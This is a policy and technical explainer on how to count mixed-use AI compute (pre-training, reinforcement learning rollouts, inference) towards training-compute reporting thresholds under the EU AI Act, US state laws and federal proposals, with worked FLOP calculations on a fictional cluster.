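# Classifying Mixed-Use Compute as Training or Non-Training under AI Reporting Thresholds

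## What mixed-use compute is and why it must be classified

Mixed-use compute is computing hardware that trains AI models and also does other work, either at the same time or in turn. Most large AI installations are mixed-use. A company may use one set of chips to train a new model, test ideas for the next one and answer customers' questions, and it may move chips between these jobs within a day.

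How much mixed-use compute counts as training matters because some laws, including the EU's AI Act, attach duties to a fixed amount of computing. A run trigger sets a threshold on the compute used to train one model, while a capacity trigger sets a threshold on how much a cluster of chips could compute, whatever its owner does with it. A capacity trigger leaves little to dispute once someone has counted the chips. A run trigger is harder to apply because the developer, the firm that rents out the hardware or the regulator has to go through a mixed record of work and decide which parts are training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) studies what the firms that supply computing power could do for regulators, and singles out two facts about any job, its type (such as large-scale training or inference) and the amount of compute it consumed.

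### Accelerators, operations and utilisation

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), including Nvidia's H100, which analysts usually use as the standard for comparing accelerators. Developers combine thousands of accelerators into a cluster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of GPU clusters, counts chips as one cluster only if they are on a continuous campus, without significant physical separation.

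Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The rate of work is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A run trigger is an amount of work, set in FLOP, while a capacity trigger is a rate, set in FLOP/s.

Manufacturers quote a peak rate for each chip. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or nearly a thousand trillion operations a second. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model trained with 8-bit numbers on a chip with the same 16-bit peak as the H100. So even the peak rate depends on the number format the developer chooses.

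Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak performance by the number of chips to get a cluster's theoretical performance. No cluster reaches this in real work, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training and for fine-tuning on examples. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix gives 1% to 10%, and they don't explain the difference. With either range, an hour of reinforcement learning generally involves fewer operations than an hour of pre-training on the same chip.

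### What the chips do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Pre-training sets those numbers. The developer feeds in batches of text from an enormous collection, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and on the forward pass the model predicts each next token. The software then measures the error in the predictions. On the backward pass, it calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would have reduced the error, then adjusts the parameters and moves to the next batch. A large run repeats this loop for weeks or months on thousands of synchronized accelerators. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

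Fine-tuning runs the same training loop on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or to adapt it to one field.

Inference runs only the forward pass. The model reads a request and produces its answer one token at a time, without changing its parameters. Utilisation tends to be low because the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each new token and does relatively little arithmetic with them each time.

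Reinforcement learning contains both kinds of work. The current model first attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and each attempt is called a rollout. A program or another model scores the rollouts. An update then adjusts the parameters, using forward and backward passes much like those of pre-training, to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. The updated model produces the next round of rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

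An accelerator does much the same arithmetic, in much the same way, whether it is generating a reinforcement learning rollout or answering a customer. The difference is that the rollout is then used for training. Someone who classifies jobs by what the chips are doing will therefore tend to count rollouts as inference, while someone who classifies them by purpose will tend to count them as training. Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning as inference-heavy, so the choice of method affects how a good deal of compute is classified.

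Several other jobs are similarly hard to classify. Developers use existing models to write training examples, known as synthetic data. They run experiments, which are mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before a large run, and evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that Claude increasingly runs experiments, generates and processes training data, and automates evaluations. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports that the company said the value of its internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. List prices are a poor measure of compute, but a rise that large means that a fast-growing part of inference does not serve customers.

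### Why operators share hardware

Customer demand rises and falls over the day, and training can be postponed. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes this pattern at Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres that runs Claude on a million of Amazon's own Trainium 2 chips. Most of the chips do inference, but in the evening Anthropic uses some for training runs, which it pauses during the day when inference picks up. Rainier also spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, so it is several clusters under Epoch AI's definition, and a rule that applies to "a cluster" would have to specify whether Rainier counts as one or several.

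The other reason is that idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones. Anthropic had committed $518 billion or more to computing infrastructure by September 2026, and about 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic spends less with Google than the agreed minimum, it has to pay the difference. Running out of chips is expensive too. In the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, which draws on the amended filing. Such a company has a strong financial reason to move chips off training when customer demand rises and back when it falls.

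In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). It does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. When hardware is shared this way, a label such as "training cluster" is accurate only at a particular moment, so the classification has to apply to jobs or to hours of chip time.

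Hardware also changes use as it ages. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a report by the investment firm Mirae Asset that the developer xAI had moved all its core training from its Colossus 1 cluster to the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic now uses Colossus 1 for inference. A registration that recorded Colossus 1 as training hardware would have gone out of date even though the chips had not moved.

### How AI companies divide their compute

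The public evidence comes from press reports of investor documents and, since early 2026, from stock-market filings. Nearly all of it is in money.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The R&D figure is uncertain because it adds $3 billion that the press reported for training to $2 billion for research, which Epoch AI derived by assuming that a reported $1 billion charge was half of an outlay spread over two years. The underlying documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. They also presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

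Denain and Wu then estimated the share of R&D compute that goes into final training runs, meaning the pre-training and later training that produce a released model. For OpenAI, the share was 9.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The January 2026 listings of two smaller Chinese developers allowed the same estimate for Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%). The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's ratio to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's share from the R&D total.

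Serving has since grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Anthropic's serving share looks smaller. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware calculated that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that. Free access to Claude accounted for at most another $640 million, which leaves about two thirds for training, research and internal use. In 2025, inference was about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending, according to press figures that Epoch AI collected.

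| Company and period | Serving customers, share of compute spending | Final runs, share of R&D compute spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% | 9.6% | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | no estimate | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 40% | no estimate | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27%, free access excluded | no estimate | Tom's Hardware |
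| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | about 21% | 22.6% | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | about 5% | 12.3% | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the final-run shares cover a full year of spending and the serving shares a shorter period. One Epoch AI page also gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $141 million for twelve months, while another gives $142 million for nine of the same months, so at least one figure is probably wrong. Company accounts are an even worse guide to the compute split because they include other costs. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* summarises OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which show $19.18 billion for R&D and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue. Reading these figures as a compute split would give about 72% to 28%, far from Epoch AI's even division.

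Money is also the wrong unit for a threshold set in FLOP. Denain and Wu convert a model's operation count into dollars by dividing it by the chip's peak rate times its utilisation, which gives hours, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Spending therefore depends on chip hours, and experiments use those hours less efficiently than final runs because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and engineers debug. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, but companies seldom publish the utilisation figures needed to calculate the difference.

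### The running example

The later sections work through one case, a step at a time. The company is fictional and all the figures are invented for illustration.

The company runs 50,000 H100-class accelerators, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for 100 days. All the training is for one model. The company divides the accelerators' hours as follows.

| Workload | Share of accelerator-hours | Utilisation |
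|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48% | 40% |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 4% | 40% |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | 14% | 20% |
| Private synthetic data | 6% | 20% |
| Experiments | 8% | 40% |
| Evaluations | 2% | 20% |
| Customer inference | 18% | 20% |

An accelerator-hour is one accelerator running for one hour, regardless of how many operations it performs. "Private" synthetic data is data the company generates for its own use and does not publish.

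The example's scale is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and 50,000 chips would be about 3% of the capacity it attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. The mix is less typical because experiments take a far smaller share than in the spending figures above, so the example resembles one cluster during a large training run more than a company's whole fleet. The 40% for pre-training is also a little above Denain and Wu's range, which they set low because the chips in their sample have slower memory and links than the H100.

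A rule requires the company to report once a single model's cumulative training compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP. Cumulative training compute means all the operations that the rule counts towards that model's training. Must the company report?

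## Finding the threshold that applies

Whether the example company must report depends on what the rule measures. Governments have written or proposed rules based on four different things: the computing used to train one model, the peak computing rate of a cluster, what a customer does with rented chips, and the size of the company. The same 50,000 accelerators can be above the threshold under one rule and far below it under another.

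### The EU's AI Act and other national laws

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks competently, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is then treated as posing systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, on top of the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

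The provider also has to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies allocate compute to a large run well before it starts, so the two weeks can begin before most of the training is done. On a shared cluster, the provider has to forecast how many chip hours will go to training and how many will go back to customers.

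A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. Under the criteria in an annex to the Act, it can judge training compute from other figures, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training.

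The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can also generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The guidelines also list the activities that count towards a model's total, and they treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The lower figure seldom raises a classification problem on a large cluster. The example cluster could perform 10²³ operations in 34 minutes at its peak rate.

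Summaries sometimes confuse the two thresholds. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives 10²⁵ FLOP as the EU's threshold for regulating general-purpose models, but that is the threshold for presuming systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. These duties are separate from the rules on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

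South Korea also has a training-run threshold. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a level set in the enforcement decree. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in China. They contain no compute threshold, so how a company uses its chips doesn't affect whether they apply.

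### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states, beginning with California, have passed laws with a compute threshold ten times the EU's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, experiments or evaluations, and it doesn't specify whether "reinforcement learning" includes the rollouts as well as the updates.

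California's threshold includes integer operations, a small difference from the EU's, which is stated only in floating-point operations. Developers sometimes run inference with 8-bit or 4-bit integers to save time. Rollouts generated this way could count towards the Californian total but, on a literal reading, not the European one.

As first passed, New York's law combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27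 March 2026, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's definition almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the cost test, under which a company with a shared cluster would have had to price the training share as well as count its operations.

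Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three laws add a test of company size. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. In California and New York, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue can therefore pass 10²⁶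 operations and have reporting duties in those states without facing these penalties if it fails to meet them.

The laws apply to whoever trains the model, so a cloud company that only rents out the chips isn't a frontier developer, even if a customer trains a model entirely on them.

California and New York cover a developer that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, so the company has to decide what will count toward it before the run has finished. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, covers a developer that "initiates the training" of a frontier model and does not mention intention.

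None of these state laws requires developers to routinely report their compute totals. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, but the statute lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state office that administers the law can require more information and write rules, so it could ask for the total or define what counts toward it. Until it does, each company calculates its own total privately, and a company that leaves out its rollouts may never have to defend that choice.

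By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A run trigger on a mixed-use cluster does badly on all three. The developer can't know in January how many chips customer demand will take back by June, the count depends on labels for many kinds of work, and the job records belong to the developer.

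### Capability tests and the federal bills

No US federal law sets a compute threshold for reporting. The current executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out mandatory licensing and sets no compute threshold, so the classification of mixed-use compute doesn't affect whether a model is covered. A developer can't work out its status from its own records and has to ask the government.

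The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte (R-CA) introduced in the House in July. Its definition of a frontier model again starts at 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its company-size test differs from the states'. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The Commerce Department could raise any of these numbers by regulation but could not lower them.

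The spending test would raise the same mixed-use problem, but in dollars. The bill's definition of development spending covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but doesn't list serving customers. A developer might spend $1.6 billion on a shared cluster over three years, half of it for customers, and little on other development. It would be a large developer if all the cluster spending counted and a smaller one if only half did, and the bill has no method for making the split. The split wouldn't change how the largest companies are classified. Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 alone would put it well over $1 billion, even without the share that served customers.

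Anthropic has also drafted a bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill would apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A developer that met the revenue test would therefore be covered however it classified its compute spending.

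Neither proposal looks close to becoming law. In September the FRONTIER Act was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The office of Lori Trahan, the Democrat who worked with Obernolte on the original draft, said the bill would federalise the three states' frontier laws. Bills that this Congress hasn't passed lapse in January, when the new one begins. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects bipartisan interest in frontier safety but uncertain timing under divided government. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. For now, a developer in the United States has to plan around the state laws.

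### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposals

The United States came closest to a federal compute threshold under President Biden. Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models and from anyone acquiring a large computing cluster. The department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, then proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months.

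The proposed rule had a capacity trigger and a run trigger, which covered any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, and a separate survey. The rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including reinforcement learning from human feedback. It applied the threshold to each run, whereas the state laws add up all the training of one model. The definition left it unclear whether pre-training and a later round of reinforcement learning were one run or two.

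The capacity trigger covered acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second "for AI training, without sparsity". The machines had to be connected, directly or through other machines in the cluster, by links faster than 300 gigabits a second. Executive Order 14110 had used a provisional test with a lower link speed, 100 gigabits a second, and had required the machines to be in a single data centre. The proposed rule dropped the single-data-centre requirement, so a group of sites like Amazon's Project Rainier could have counted as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

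The phrase "for AI training" describes the performance figure and does not exempt clusters that do something else. The H100's peak rate with 32-bit numbers is about a fifteenth of its rate with the 16-bit numbers common in training, so the rule needed to specify which peak to use. Similarly, "without sparsity" excludes the doubled rates that manufacturers also quote, which a chip reaches only when it can skip multiplications by zero.

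The rest of the rule supports this reading. Getting the cluster triggered the duty to report it, whatever the owner did with it, and the department wanted information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop dual-use foundation models". A company that used its cluster only to answer customers' questions would still have had to report it. So would the new operator of a cluster such as Colossus 1, which went from training to inference, if the cluster was large enough.

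A cluster at the capacity trigger would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its peak rate, or about a month at 40% utilisation. The trigger therefore covered companies that could complete a reportable run fairly quickly, whether or not they intended to.

Secondary accounts of the rule can mislead. In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, Egan, Simon and colleagues attach the term "large-scale computing cluster" to the run trigger, but the official text uses it for the capacity trigger. A reader who relied on their summary could wrongly conclude that only clusters used for training were reportable.

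The department invited comments on the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The first objection is strong because operations measure what went into a model, and a well-designed model can do more with fewer of them. This is presumably why the 2026 executive order tests ability directly. The second objection was weaker when Omaar made it, because the department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced, and that 10²⁶ operations was beyond all or virtually all models in use. That has started to change. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and some of the developers may well be less wealthy.

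A separate Commerce proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of a large model with potential for malicious hacking. For these reports, the provisional test in Executive Order 14110 combined both triggers, requiring more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Mixed use is hardest to deal with under this kind of rule, because the cloud provider has to report while the customer knows what the chips are doing. A provider can count the chips a customer rents and the hours it keeps them, but the type of job, the other fact Heim and colleagues identify, is much harder to establish from outside.

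Neither proposal was final when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The proposed reporting rule for developers and clusters was written to carry out that order. The cloud proposal lost the order's instruction on AI training, although its identity checks also rested on an older order from 2021. The proposals are now useful mainly as models for drafting, especially the capacity trigger, which none of the state laws has.

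### The running example

The example cluster's peak rate is 50,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, just under half the proposed capacity trigger of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The company would need about 101,000 H100-class accelerators to reach the trigger.

This calculation uses the 16-bit rate. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast, and some developers now train partly in 8-bit formats. If the rule counted these operations, the cluster's peak would be about 9.9 × 10¹⁹, and fewer than 600 extra accelerators would put it over the threshold. The lower 8-bit rate that Denain and Wu used for a similar chip gives 7.6 × 10¹⁹. The capacity trigger doesn't require a company to classify its work, but the proposed rule didn't specify a number format, so a company with between about 50,000 and 101,000 H100s would have had reason to ask the department which rate to use.

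Run triggers are easier to apply when the threshold is converted into days of the whole cluster running at its peak rate. The example cluster would need 2.3 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and 23 days to perform 10²⁶. Pre-training takes 48% of the accelerator-hours over 100 days, at 40% utilisation, which is equivalent to 19 days at the peak rate. Pre-training alone is therefore far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the company has to notify the Commission however it labels its other work. Pre-training falls a few days short of a 10²⁶ threshold, so whether the company crosses that one depends on what other compute counts.

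| Rule | What it counts | Number | Status in December 2026 | Does mixed use matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption | One model's training | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Yes, if pre-training alone doesn't pass the line |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose indicator | One model's training | More than 10²³ FLOP | In use | Seldom on a large cluster |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | One model's training | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | Yes |
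| California, SB 53 | One model's training; company revenue for the heavier duties | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than $500 million a year | In force | Yes, for the compute test |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As California | As California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, for the compute test |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As California | As California | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Yes, for the compute test |
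| FRONTIER Act | One model's training; company revenue and AI spending | More than 10²⁶ operations; for a large developer, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over 36 months | Bill in a House committee | Yes, in operations and in dollars |
| Executive order of June 2026 | A model's hacking ability | None | In force, voluntary | No |
| Commerce proposal of September 2024, run trigger | One training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | Never final; parent order rescinded | Yes |
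| Commerce proposal of September 2024, capacity trigger | A cluster's peak rate | More than 10²⁰ operations a second, with links above 300 gigabits a second | Never final; parent order rescinded | No |
| Commerce proposal of January 2024 for cloud providers | A foreign customer's training | More than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of 10²⁰ operations a second (provisional test) | Not final when the order behind its AI provisions was rescinded | Yes, and the provider must judge it from outside |

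## Measuring the compute each workload uses

A developer's records usually contain chip hours, job names and token counts rather than operation counts, so someone has to convert them into FLOP for each workload. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. It measures how much compute a job used but does not identify the kind of job, since the same accelerators could carry out one large training run, train several small models or serve a finished one.

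The closer a developer's total compute is to the threshold, the more careful the accounting has to be. Some developers are far enough away that a single multiplication shows whether they exceed it.

### The ceiling check

The first calculation ignores utilisation and multiplies the number of accelerators (N) by the seconds they were available (L) and their peak rate (H). The product, N·L·H, is the most work the hardware could have done. If it is below the threshold, the developer can stop, because the training total must also be below the threshold however the workloads are labelled. A thousand H100s running for 100 days could do at most 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Ten thousand could do at most 8.5 × 10²⁵, so their owner could rule out crossing a 10²⁶ threshold but not the EU's.

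The second check counts only undisputed training compute, meaning the forward and backward passes that adjust the model's own parameters. If that sum is over the threshold, the developer has to report, however the remaining compute is classified. Classification matters only when the threshold lies between this sum and the figure from the first check.

The example company had 50,000 accelerators for 8.64 million seconds (100 days) at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which gives a ceiling of 4.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is above both the EU and US thresholds, so the company has to go on to measure the compute each workload used.

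The ceiling is reliable only if its inputs are not underestimated. H must be the peak rate for the fastest number format used in any of the work. N and L must cover all the hardware used to develop the model, including chips the company rented for a month and the cluster used to train an earlier version that the model was built on.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, accepts this kind of calculation as a first screen to find models that need a more precise count. A cloud provider can make the same check without seeing inside its customers' jobs. Heim and colleagues expect that only a few of any provider's customers will have enough theoretical compute to train a frontier model.

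### Counting from the hardware

The hardware formula multiplies the ceiling by average utilisation (U):

C = N · L · H · U

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this method as one of two ways to estimate training compute. If the number of accelerators changes during a run, the provider can apply the formula to each period and add the results. For example, a run that uses a third fewer chips during the day than at night would need two calculations for each day. If the run uses several types of chip, H is the average of their peak rates, weighted by the number of each type.

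One of the European Commission's examples, Model H, is a language model with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, which replaces N and L because chip hours are the product of the two. The calculation is:

370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The guidelines give 6.5 × 10²³, which differs only because of rounding. Either figure puts Model H above the 10²³ indicator for general-purpose models and far below 10²⁵.

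The chip hours come from the developer and the peak rate from a data sheet, but the 50% utilisation is an assumption. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%. At those rates, Model H would have used between 2.6 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

A developer who measures utilisation instead of assuming it has to choose the right measurement. Most people see the figure from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring program for its chips. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) defines this figure as the percentage of time during which at least one program is active on the chip, so it doesn't measure how much of the chip the program uses. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a monitoring study on a cluster of Nvidia A100 chips, shows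 that a job can register as 100% utilisation while keeping only one of an A100's 108 processors busy. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), even a job that occupies every processor may spend much of its time waiting for memory or for other chips.

This error always overstates compute, because a chip can be active while doing little arithmetic but must be active to do any. If the example company entered 100% for pre-training instead of the true 40%, it would calculate 2.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP and report a model that may not have crossed the threshold.

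Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is closer to the measure the formula requires. An engineer calculates it by multiplying the tokens the run processes per second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the cluster's peak rate. Its weakness is that the operations per token come from the model's design, so calculating U this way already uses the second formula.

Chip counters offer a more independent figure. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates FLOP utilisation from the chip's clock speed and a single counter that records how busy its tensor cores are. These cores multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in AI. The method requires no changes to the jobs, so it suits an operator who runs other people's software, but the result is approximate, and more accurate for some programs than for others.

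### Counting from the model

The second formula ignores the chips. For a language model with P parameters that processes D tokens in training, it is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass uses about twice as many, or four. Some engineers count a combined multiply-and-add as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how it fills in its database of models, counts it as two, to match how manufacturers state peak rates.

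The European Commission's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The token count, D, includes repeats. Model G's training made 164 passes over 61 billion distinct tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The multiplier is 2 for work that uses only the forward pass, such as rollouts, synthetic data generation and customer inference. Erben and colleagues combine this with the training multiplier in a calculation for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. One late stage of its training compares the answers of the model being trained with those of a frozen copy. The model being trained uses 6 operations per parameter per token and the frozen copy uses 2, so 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters give about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pre-training the underlying model took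 about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This formula has failures of its own:

- **Sparse models.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters. P then has to be the number of active parameters, and a developer who enters the full number will overstate the total, perhaps by several times.
- **Frozen parameters.** If training leaves part of the model unchanged, that part costs about four operations per token, because the software skips the step that works out how to adjust it.
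- **Long texts.** Language models compare each token with others in the same text, and the cost of this grows with the text's length. The formula leaves it out. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. A model that trained mainly on texts of over 100,000 tokens would need the detailed count.
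- **Search.** AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it about 10¹¹, so a count of the training passes alone would miss more than 99% of the work.

The guidelines restrict the formula to "large" models, defined as those with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens they read at once. This test is no help, because a twelfth is only about 11,000 for a model that reads 131,000 tokens at once, and every modern language model has vastly more parameters than that.

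Erben and colleagues also suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to about 0.16 for models with 1-bit parameters. They derive this figure from the electricity used by each kind of arithmetic, so it measures energy use rather than the number of operations. It also conflicts with their own annex, which, like the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, counts every operation equally regardless of precision. A developer who used 0.16 would report about a fortieth of the operations the model performed.

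Both formulas require information about hardware or models that the developer may not have. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company's model, for example, knows neither the chips nor the parameters involved. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would let it make a reasonable estimate from the market price of compute if it documents its method.

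### Which formula to use

Published advice differs on whether to calculate compute from the model's operations or from hardware use. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it can, because an outsider who uses the hardware formula usually has to guess the utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum calls the model-based count more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, mainly because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to disclose the size of a model or its training data, which they guard more closely than chip hours.

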